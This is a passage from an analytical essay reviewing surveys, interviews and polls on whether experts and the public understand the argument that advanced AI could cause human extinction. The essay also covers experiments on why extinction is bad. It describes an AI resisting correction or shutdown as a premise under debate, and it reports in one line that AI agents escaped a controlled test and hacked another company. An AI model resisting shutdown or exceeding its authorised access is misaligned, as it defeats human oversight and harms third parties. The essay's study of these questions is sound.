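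The kind of expertise may have mattered. In computer vision, 57 percent rejected the alignment argument, compared with 30 percent in reinforcement learning, where people train systems by rewarding them and have seen badly chosen rewards produce ridiculous behaviour. The two groups hardly differed on instrumental incentives, at 47 and 42 percent. Each group had only about 19 people, so this pattern could easily be chance, but it would also fit if technical experience helped with step two but not especially with step three.

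### What the objections were aimed at

Some people who object to the argument reject one of its steps, while others reject a claim it does not make and have usually misunderstood it. These two kinds of objection could sound identical in the interviews.

One of the two most common objections to instrumental incentives was that developers would not design the loss function (the formula that scores a system's errors during training) that way. A similar objection to the alignment argument was also common. A researcher who says this may mean that people can train a system to accept correction, or to be indifferent to being switched off. If that is feasible, a capable system would not necessarily resist its operators, and step three no longer supports the rest of the argument. Another researcher may mean only that no sensible developer would tell a machine to preserve itself. That is true, but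 step three doesn't require anyone to do so, as Gates had just explained. Both replies fall in the same category of the count.

The other common objection to instrumental incentives was that humans or other AI systems would oversee the AI. This is the security engineer's position, and it denies step four. The reply that developers will test systems and add safeguards before release is much the same, although anyone who relies on testing a finished superintelligence is making the civil servant's mistake.

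The most frequent answer to the alignment argument was, roughly, that researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. Shermohammed and Gates warn that the responses in this category varied widely. The strongest version is that step two won't stay true for long enough to matter. Engineers have fixed many defects in the normal course of development, but anyone who relies on this answer also needs a reason to think that the fix will come before the first system that nobody can correct.

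Some interviewees pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Companies pursue goals that hardly anyone endorses, and society copes. Shermohammed and Gates interpret this as the view that misaligned AI can be no worse than misaligned people. That is reasonable for machines about as capable as people, but the argument is about machines that are much more capable. The comparison therefore answers it only if the interviewee also has grounds for thinking that such machines will not exist or would not be much more powerful than people. An interviewer could check this by asking whether a company that could outwit every government would still be a tolerable nuisance.

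Seventeen people said that misuse of AI by humans was the bigger problem, and eleven said that humanity faces other, more dangerous risks. Both remarks are about priorities, and a person could make either one while accepting all five steps of the argument.

The 22 percent who thought that humanity would never build very general AI were less likely to accept the two arguments. This seems odd, since Gates asked what highly intelligent systems would do, and someone who doesn't expect such systems to be built can still reason about what they would do. Perhaps these researchers answered a different question, about whether there is anything to worry about. Or perhaps one view of the technology shaped all their answers, because someone who thinks today's methods merely fit curves to data will find it hard to imagine that they could produce a system that schemes to avoid being shut down.

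### Five months later

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed yes-or-no questions to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51 percent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work.

The 51 percent includes everyone who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, in whichever direction, so it does not measure how many were persuaded. Among people who had accepted the alignment argument, 45 percent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 percent of everyone else. Shermohammed and Gates suggest that even unconvinced participants found the discussion interesting. Some of those who accepted the argument may already have believed it, and so had less to change. A few of the others could have come away with firmer doubts, which would also be a lasting effect.

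The figures on action are too small to support firm conclusions. Nine of the twelve people who did something new had accepted the alignment argument, which might suggest a link between belief and action, but only five had accepted the instrumental incentives argument, a lower rate than among the other respondents. Thirteen interviewees had said they might be interested in working on alignment, usually adding that they would need to learn more or have a specific research question, but none of them reported any new action.

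The interviews had no control argument equivalent to Grace and Young's text about music. Gates thinks that people's relationship with the interviewer affects how open they are, separately from how persuasive the arguments are, and mentions coming across as noticeably friendly. Some researchers may therefore have said "valid" partly to be agreeable. No one scored whether they could explain the arguments back. Gates measured informed endorsement, in the sense that someone had explained each argument properly and stayed to answer questions, which is a good deal better than showing people four lines on a screen.

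### What sceptical experts have heard of

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Severin Field (2025) asked more directly what AI experts know about the subject. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10 percent. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to around 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn connections and researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, a safety programme that supported the survey.

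Participants rated their familiarity with eight concepts on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract states that only 21 percent had heard of it, which is too low because it leaves out people who knew only the name or a little about it.) More participants knew the alignment problem well or fairly well (47 percent), and 33 percent had at most heard of it.

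They then said how far they agreed with nine statements. Field based the statements on objections that Claude, a language model, extracted from 42 of Gates's interviews. Forty-three percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, 37 percent that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least a fifth of the sample therefore agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned. The two views are compatible, though acquiescence bias would produce the same answers.

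Field concludes that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The evidence is that experts who thought AIs would be mere tools also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that the off switch would work, and to want AI sooner. This shows that the opinions are connected, but not that there are two camps. Opinions would correlate in the same way if experts were spread between these two views, with most of them near the middle.

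The written answers are more revealing than the ratings. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant wrote "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" If so, present methods will not produce the systems the argument is about, and the rest of it does not apply. Another wrote that language models are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives", which disputes the unstated assumption that the system has goals. Both answers identify a point where the argument could fail. A third participant named as the top misconception the belief that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models, which could serve as a reply to the other two.

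Other answers concern a different argument. One participant contrasted "evil AI destroying humanity" with evil corporations that use AI unethically, and thought the second more pressing. Another described the misconception as the belief that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. This answer is ambiguous. If the participant thinks the worried experts believe this, they have misunderstood the experts, since no step in their argument involves consciousness or malice. But they may have meant that the public misunderstands the experts in this way, in which case they are right.

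Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, including an explanation of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Nobody's views changed much, which Field takes as a sign of robust worldviews. But 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so each passage had about 22 readers, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

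### Does unfamiliarity explain the scepticism?

The experts least familiar with the safety concepts were also the least concerned. Field cautiously infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. This idea appeals to people worried about AI because it implies that sceptics would become more concerned if they read more.

Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation of −0.23 with the view that risks are overstated, where 0 would mean no connection and −1 a perfect one. By the usual measure, this accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers.

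Field found that 15 percent of participants familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn an AI off, against 41 percent of the rest. Recruitment explains part of this gap. The safety researchers in the sample knew the concepts and came mostly from a fellowship for people who are already concerned. Every average that Field reports for this group is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. Their average agreement with the statement was 1.29 out of 5, too low for any of the seven to have agreed. If all seven were in the familiar group, removing them would raise the 15 percent to between 20 and 25, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

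The causation could also run the other way. People who worry about AI read about it and pick up the vocabulary, while people who think the topic is science fiction rarely read papers about instrumental convergence. A survey conducted at a single point in time cannot separate this from Field's explanation.

In Field's results, the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts than the others were. A sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that concern about AI comes from ignorance of engineering, but that inference calls for as much caution as the original one.

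Knowing a term is different from understanding an argument. Forty-three percent of the participants had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training examples. Many of them must do this, or something very like it, regularly at work, so they understand the idea without knowing its name. The same seems to be true of instrumental convergence. Fifty-one percent agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, more than twice the share who claimed to know the concept well or fairly well. Some of those who chose "Know it well" may also have known the term without understanding the idea.

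Gates's interviews are a better test of whether scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, because people who didn't know the idea had it explained to them. About 57 of the 97 researchers had never heard of AI alignment, and 30 of those, slightly over half, accepted the alignment argument. Among those who knew the term, a little over 60 percent accepted it. If scepticism were mostly due to unfamiliarity, the difference ought to be much larger. Forty people heard the argument from someone well versed in it, could ask whatever they liked, and never called it valid.

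In Gates's sample, researchers from higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, and those who accepted them had notably higher h-indices, a measure based on how often other researchers cite someone's papers. These were two comparisons among a great many, and prestige is a poor substitute for a test of understanding. Still, they count against the opposite theory, that only people who know little about AI accept the argument, and make it hard to dismiss either side as uninformed.

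A reader of Gates's first transcripts commented that many AI researchers are well aware of the risk arguments and hold more nuanced views than people in AI safety assume. Gates answered that most of the interviewees in the larger sample had not thought much about the long-term future or heard of alignment. Both could be right, because the reader had seen a batch of 11 transcripts that included the five recommended researchers, who were unusually well read. So some sceptical researchers have hardly considered the arguments while others have considered and rejected them, and a survey that measures only agreement cannot distinguish the two groups.

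### What informed opponents disagree about

*Why They Disagree* offers a way to examine the well-read sceptics, who are more instructive than the others. In the version revised in September 2026, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used language models to extract chains of reasoning from 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, in which scientists and executives often talk for two or three hours. The researchers then used the models to look for premises that could not both be true for each pair of opposing speakers, and to separate the "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled.

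One pair consists of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent. LeCun has put it below 1 percent. The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which were roots:

- whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for people to improve the safeguards as they go;
- whether well-behaved AI systems could be used to stop rogue ones;
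- whether the historical pattern, in which people develop countermeasures to each new technology, holds for a danger that allows no second chance.

All three disagreements bear on step four and on the question of second attempts. Each man understands the other's argument, and neither thinks that extinction would be acceptable. They disagree about what will happen and in what order. The other four disagreements, including one over whether AI development is more like refining a jet engine or building a perpetual-motion machine, all depend on whether progress will be gradual.

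Even so, part of LeCun's reasoning does not address the argument directly. One of his premises, as the models summarise it, is that evolution gave social animals a desire to dominate and that people have no reason to build such a desire into machines. Step three does not depend on a desire to dominate, so this premise does not answer it. He also claims that developers can give future systems explicit guardrails, such as an instruction to obey humans, and this claim does deny step two. An expert can evidently reach the same conclusion from both an objection that works and one that doesn't.

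The pattern holds across the 7,477 pairs of opposing conclusions about existential risk in which the models found a disagreement. Claims about present or past facts made up 39 percent of the premises but only 19 percent of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11 percent of the premises and 26 percent of the root disagreements, while causal claims made up 29 and 40 percent respectively. If the optimists simply lacked information, we would expect more of the root disagreements to be about present or past facts.

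That is suggestive, but the method overstates the speakers' understanding. For 76 percent of the conclusions, the models supplied at least one unstated premise, on the assumption that the speaker was being coherent. This is fair to a guest who left out something obvious, but it also makes a guest who had never thought about the missing step look as though he understood the argument. A test of understanding would have to leave the gap for the speaker to fill.

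*Why They Disagree* also cites a project in which Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together small groups of experts with opposing views on AI risk for months of structured discussion. The experts' opinions barely converged. By the end, the sceptics had heard the case for concern at far greater length than any of Gates's interviewees, so unfamiliarity with it is not a plausible explanation for their doubts.

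## Experiments on what people think makes extinction bad

The experts discussed so far argue about whether AI will cause human extinction and take it for granted that extinction would be bad. One obvious reason is that everyone alive would die. Another reason, which is easier to overlook, is the loss of every later generation. Extinction from any cause would have this effect, and people who warn of extinction don't always mention it. Whether people notice it unaided is therefore a fair test of the second level of understanding, grasping the implications.

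### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a way to separate the two reasons at the end of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In a passage quoted in Philosophy Now's *What's The Worst That Could Happen*, he compares three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population;
3. a nuclear war that kills 100 percent.

Almost everyone would rank these from best to worst in that order. Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and the 99 percent war is greater or smaller than the difference between the two wars. EA Forum's *Derek Parfit* explains that he thought most people would consider the first difference greater, while he considered the second greater.

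If eight billion people are alive, a war that kills 99 percent of them causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds only 80 million more. Measured in deaths, the step from peace to that war is 99 times as large as the step from the war to extinction. But the 80 million survivors could have children, and Parfit's point, as summarised by the British Psychological Society, was that civilisation could then continue for millions of years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has offered 10^16 future lives as a conservative estimate of humanity's potential, more than a million times the number of people now alive.

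Whether people count only the living or also later generations often makes no practical difference. A voter who thinks a machine will kill everyone has reason enough to oppose it without considering later generations. The distinction matters when a government must choose which danger to remove. For example, it might be able to remove either a 1 percent chance that everyone dies or a 2 percent chance that 80 percent of people die. The first option prevents 80 million expected deaths and the second 128 million, so someone who counts only the living should choose the second, while someone who also counts later generations would probably choose the first.

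### Five versions of the question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put Parfit's question to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome to 80 percent to make recovery seem more plausible. That would leave about 1.6 billion people, roughly as many as were alive in 1900.

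Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and total extinction as worst were then asked which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent of people dying or the one between 80 and 100 percent dying. Schubert and colleagues count participants who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The researchers randomly assigned the largest sample, 1,251 British people, to five versions of the question. In the plain version, 213 of 257 participants gave the expected ranking. Only 50 of those 213 (23 percent) found extinction uniquely bad, and Parfit had correctly predicted that most people would not.

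In the second version, the catastrophe killed zebras, which the researchers chose because losing them would hardly affect humans. In the third, it left people unable to have children but killed nobody. The fourth was the plain version plus a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the fifth, humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless it went extinct, and the 80 percent catastrophe would only delay this utopia.

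The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They gave the plain and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
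|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not used | not used |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not used | not used |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not used | not used |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages leave out anyone who did not rank the outcomes in the expected order, which matters most for the students. In the plain version, this excluded 34 of 99 students, some of whom may have thought the world would be better without people. Among the British public, the exclusions make little difference to the pattern. With everyone included, the shares are 19 percent for the plain version, 39 percent for the reminder and 67 percent for utopia.

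Schubert and colleagues included the zebra and sterility versions to test whether the figure in the plain version was low because people feel so strongly for the human victims that they think mainly about the immediate suffering and death. People feel less strongly for zebras, and sterility kills no one. The zebra result appeared in both countries. The sterility result was weaker in the United States, where the rise from 19 to 29 percent could be due to chance.

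Many participants therefore think that losing the last members of a species is a special kind of loss, but they apply this idea more readily to zebras than to humans. They may have a different value in mind for zebras, since a person can want the world to contain zebras without caring about the happiness of zebras not yet born. In the sterility version, if everybody were sterile, the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to feed or nurse it, so even someone who cares only about people alive today has a reason to find the step from 80 to 100 percent large.

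As of October 2026, nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated the comparison. In the closest later work, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked simpler questions. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 percent said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Schubert and colleagues had found 78 percent in a separate survey of 183 Americans.

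Coleman and colleagues also showed 185 Americans a list of possible reasons why extinction might be good or bad. Participants most strongly endorsed three reasons for calling it bad: the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first two concern more than the people killed, so Americans evidently recognise the long-term loss when they see it on a list. However, recognising a reason on a list is easier than thinking of it unaided. Acquiescence bias is again possible, since some participants may rate any respectable reason highly.

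### Numbers too large to feel

People can know a death toll and still not grasp it. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this psychic numbing. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), he argues that large numbers of deaths arouse little feeling, and that without feeling people don't act. Newman had the same worry about billions of miles. Slovic compares psychic numbing with eyesight. In some studies, a light four times as intense as another looks only twice as bright. Similarly, the 88th death in a disaster seems to add less than the first.

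One experiment he cites is from *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997). Participants imagined an agency that funds medical research and said how many lives an institute would have to save from a disease to deserve $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000.

The grant was the same for both diseases, so if participants had cared only about the number of lives saved, they would have answered 9,000 for each. If they had cared only about the proportion saved, they would have required 60 percent for the disease with more victims too, or 174,000 lives. Their answer for that disease fell between these two figures and was far above 9,000.

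The wider evidence is mixed. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the 1997 paper's two refugee studies, but not its medical funding study, with 4,799 participants in total. Both studies concerned aid that would save the same number of refugees in a small camp or a large one. In one study, both attempts matched the original finding that people valued the aid more in the small camp. In the other, all three attempts produced the opposite result. Numbing therefore seems to depend a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

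A stronger claim, that compassion begins to fade with the second victim, is also uncertain. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) gave Swedish students 70 crowns and invited them to donate some of it. The students donated an average of 24.5 crowns when the appeal showed one hungry child and 21.5 when it showed two, a small difference that only just reached statistical significance. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports finding no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

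Numbing could affect Parfit's comparison, depending on how strongly it compresses large numbers. Suppose someone cares about all of Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, and the badness she feels grows with the square root of the lives lost, roughly as brightness does in Slovic's example. The felt badness is then 80,000 for the 80 percent catastrophe, with its 6.4 billion deaths, and about 100 million for extinction. She still finds the step from that catastrophe to extinction more than a thousand times greater than the step from no catastrophe to that one.

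Now suppose that her feeling follows a logarithm, the law that the physicist Gustav Fechner proposed for sensation in the 19th century. If a single death counts as zero, the 80 percent catastrophe scores 9.8 and extinction scores 16. The step from the catastrophe to extinction is 6.2, which is smaller than the 9.8 before it, so she gives the same answer as the majority even though she has thought of every future generation and cares about them all. The curves are only illustrations, but they show that numbing can produce the majority's answer even in someone who hasn't overlooked future generations.

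Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20 percent. Among participants who first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, the median for extinction was 9.5 percent. Considering the city first may have helped them appreciate the scale of extinction, although some may simply have felt obliged to give a lower figure for the worse disaster.

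### Missing the future or giving it no weight

The British Psychological Society's summary says that most people do not share Parfit's view "until they are forced to go beyond their gut feeling" and reflect on the long term. On this reading, the majority gave their answer because they had failed to think.

But someone can understand that extinction ends human history without regarding that as a further loss. In his last essay, unfinished when he died in January 2017, Parfit described optimists who believe that most lives are worth living, yet hold that one outcome cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for somebody. On this view, people who never exist lose nothing, so going from 80 to 100 percent of people dying adds only the deaths of the remaining fifth of humanity. That is a smaller difference than going from zero to 80 percent. Parfit thought these optimists were mistaken, but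 they understood the implication as well as he did. They are in much the same position as the security engineer, though they dispute a value rather than a premise.

The reminder version provides the best evidence for telling these people apart from those who overlooked the future. Participants read that humanity could go on to a long future if it survived, even after the 80 percent catastrophe, and would have no future if everyone died. They did not read that this future would be good. Someone who had already thought of the future, or who gives it no weight, had little reason to answer differently because of the reminder.

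Yet the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. This suggests that roughly a quarter of participants cared about the long-term future but had not thought of it. The word "until" in the British Psychological Society's summary still seems too strong, because half of the British participants and 61 percent of the Americans still gave the majority's answer when shown the implication.

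The rise may exaggerate how many people had overlooked the future. The request to "please remember to consider" the long-term consequences, partly in bold type, hinted fairly strongly at what the researchers had in mind. Participants also learned that humanity could recover from the 80 percent catastrophe. Anyone who had assumed that civilisation would collapse for good would have thought extinction little worse, and could sensibly have changed their answer because their forecast had changed, even if they had already considered the future.

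People's forecasts of how good the future will be probably explain much of the further rise of about 27 points in the utopia version in both countries. After reading the reminder, some people may have been aware of the long-term future but doubted that it would be good enough to outweigh billions of deaths. Such people have not missed the implication or rejected the value of future lives. In the survey of 183 Americans, the average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better one tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51). But participants in the utopia version also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which may have moved some of them more than the happiness of later generations did.

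The remaining 23 percent of the British participants and 33 percent of the Americans still found the step from nothing to 80 percent greater when extinction would mean losing a utopia. This group should include Parfit's optimists, and may well include quite a few of them, along with people who were insensitive to the numbers or not paying attention. When the 183 Americans rated whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, their average was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. The public doesn't seem to have a firm view on the value that Parfit's answer relies on.

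Schubert and colleagues suggest that more reflection might lead more people to agree with Parfit. Participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The 86 percent among people focused on existential risk doesn't clearly support this, because the researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where many had probably come across Parfit's argument. They may have reached his answer by reflecting on it or picked it up from the people around them. Oxford students are a fairly reflective group, yet most of those who ranked the outcomes as expected agreed with the majority of the public in the plain version.

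An open-ended question would separate the groups better than any of these comparisons. Before asking which difference is greater, a researcher could ask participants what would be lost if everyone died that would not be lost if 80 percent did. Participants who mention only the additional deaths have probably not thought of later generations. If they write that there would never be any more people, but still judge the difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying to be greater, they have noticed the implication and given it less weight than Parfit did.

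## Opinion polls that name AI and polls that do not

Most of the evidence about public opinion on AI existential risk comes from closed questions, in which a pollster names the danger and offers a set of answers. These questions are easy to ask and count, but they introduce the idea to people who may never have considered it, and people can pick an answer without having a reason for it. A few researchers have instead used an unprompted question, which asks for possible causes of human extinction without mentioning AI. Far fewer people cite AI when the question does not mention it.

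### One sentence and its many readings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI scientists and executives. They called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Pollsters soon put the sentence to the public. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives the result of the research group's first survey: 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed. When YouGov polled American voters in the same year for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 70 percent agreed. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024, agreement was only about 40 percent. (An audience at a Harvard lecture answered the same question in March 2026.)

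The percentages don't show whether the students' low figure reflects what they know. The students may have thought about the argument and found a weak step, or they may have taken the comparison with nuclear war more literally than most voters did. Even with a random sample of 273, chance could move the figure by about 6 points in either direction.

The sentence is also open to several readings. Rethink Priorities notes that "alongside" could mean that AI is just as important as pandemics and nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it should be counted among the world's risks. The signatories did not specify how large the risk is or how AI would cause extinction, so people can agree with the sentence whether they expect a machine to escape human control or terrorists to design a virus with a chatbot's help.

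To find out why people disagree with the sentence, Rethink Priorities showed it to a new sample and asked for explanations. This time 31 percent disagreed. The researchers sorted the explanations into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Bearing on the five-step argument |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | None; it concerns ranking |
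| AI will not cause extinction | 23% | Rejects the conclusion, often without a reason |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | Concerns timing |
| People will control AI | 9% | Denies step two or step four |
| AI has benefits | 9% | None |
| AI lacks the intelligence, feelings or autonomy to do harm | 5% | Often mistakes what step three requires |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% | None |

People can raise the most common objection and still accept the whole argument. Many who raised it were objecting to the comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities notes that they might still support action to reduce the risk from AI.

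The people who answered "not yet" are harder to classify. Rethink Priorities found it striking that many of them thought nobody needs to worry now because present systems are weak. If the argument is right, they misunderstood its implications, because people may have no chance to correct the first system powerful enough to be dangerous. But they may have had other premises in mind, such as that dangerous systems are a century away or that governments could react in time. One respondent had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and observed that 39 years had passed. That is a reason not to worry yet, though it is weak evidence about the next 39 years.

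At most 15 percent of the objectors mentioned either human control or something AI lacks. Some of them misunderstood the technology. One, for example, thought that AI would only ever do what people had programmed it to do, which overlooks step two. Another admitted to not fully understanding AI and could not see why people would be unable to shut off the computer it runs on, which is a good question about step four. A third saw no reason for AI to take over because AI systems "don't experience actual emotion", an objection that the idea of instrumental convergence is meant to address.

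Rethink Priorities did not sort the comments of people who agreed, which were generally less informative. Many just repeated that AI was a risk. One wrote, "It has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously." People may write little when a statement seems obvious to them, so short comments don't prove that they had no reasons. But this answer counts toward the 59 percent even though it contains nothing specific to AI.

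### The polls of autumn 2026

By September 2026, AI risk was regularly in the news. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. A researcher had publicly left Anthropic over the danger of extinction, and heads of leading AI companies were calling for slower development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, in which 69 percent of Americans said they had followed news of the companies' call for a slowdown.

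Several pollsters asked about extinction around this time. Politico and Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Quinnipiac University published its results on 30 September in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Between 9 and 13 October, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from a panel that Ipsos recruits by random selection (ABC's report in The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The magazine *The Argument* had polled 3,008 registered voters earlier, between 29 May and 3 June (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

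| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| Politico | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Politico | A "significant" risk, or "almost certain" | 37% |
| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos | A high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |
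| *The Argument* | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | "Almost certain" | 17% |

Recent polls can support either the claim that most Americans fear extinction from AI or the claim that most do not. Differences in dates and samples may explain some of the spread, since *The Argument* polled voters before the events of the summer. But the three Politico figures come from the same people answering the same question, and they range from 17 to 63 percent depending on the cutoff used.

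The phrase "could potentially" in the Quinnipiac question covers almost anything that is not impossible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent might both truthfully say they were somewhat concerned. "Moderate" is hardly more precise, because people disagree about which probabilities count as moderate when the outcome is the end of humanity. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent.

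People may also answer such questions according to how they feel about AI in general. In the ABC poll, 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction and 34 percent saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. If people had treated both questions as forecasts, the second figure would probably have been much higher, because half of the respondents said that AI was good for them personally, and making everyday tasks easier is one of the most obvious ways it could be. Perhaps many disliked where AI was heading and chose pessimistic answers throughout, much as Scott Alexander suspected that his readers had raised all their answers together.

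Politics may also have influenced the answers. Forty percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 percent of Republicans, and 92 percent of Democrats disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. Trump has called the warnings a hoax, so some Democrats may have chosen "high risk" partly to disagree with him, though the poll does not show how many.

Support for a halt depends on the alternatives in the question. In the Politico poll, 48 percent favoured a pause and 31 percent favoured continued development; Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) adds that 22 percent did not know. The pause option included the claim that AI is already "good enough", so a person who was happy with today's chatbots could choose it without being afraid. Sixty-three percent saw at least a moderate risk, so at least 15 percent of the sample saw such a risk but did not choose a pause.

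Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to carry on would probably settle for something milder. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports on a September poll, likewise describes Americans as wanting to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent called a slowdown a good thing and 13 percent called it a bad thing.

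*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 percent thought that AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and they were about as likely to want it to protect workers. Wanting AI kept under control does not necessarily mean agreeing with the argument about loss of control, because people can want control of something without expecting to lose it.

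Jain's figures also suggest that some of these beliefs have little effect on which issues voters consider most important. Of the 27 percent of voters who thought extinction from AI likely, nearly all (25 percent of voters) did not list AI among their two most important issues. Only about one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely did list it, hardly more than the 6 percent of voters overall. The figures do not show whether these people act on the belief in other ways.

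### Fear of people who use AI

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it. Fifty-two percent chose humans, 33 percent chose AI agents, and nearly all the rest gave no opinion.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were concerned about human survival and 52 percent were more worried about human misuse, so at least 25 percent of the sample must have given both answers (73 + 52 − 100). The share could be as high as 52 percent.

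A retired nurse who worked through the COVID-19 pandemic might have read that AI could help terrorists design a worse virus, but never have encountered the argument about loss of control. She would still tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned, tell Politico that the risk was significant, and agree with the Center for AI Safety's sentence. She could give all three answers without having heard of steps two to four.

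Her fear is reasonable, and Critch and Tsimerman describe several scenarios of this kind, but it leads to different policies. She might want laboratories to check who is ordering dangerous genetic material, or companies to vet the people who use their strongest systems. Neither measure would help much if the danger came from a system that resisted correction inside the company that built it.

Two of the three arguments that moved Grace and Young's participants most were likewise about what people might do with AI.

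The 33 percent leaves out some people who worry about AI itself, because Quinnipiac made people choose between that worry and misuse. CBS News reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry that people will use the models to do harm. Many must therefore have both worries. A person who fully accepts the argument about loss of control could still tell Quinnipiac that misuse worried her more because she expected it sooner.

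Someone who worries about an "autonomous AI agent" may be thinking of a driverless lorry with faulty brakes rather than a superintelligence. Pollsters use "AI" broadly. In February 2026, for example, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether they owned a thermostat, doorbell or vacuum cleaner that used AI.

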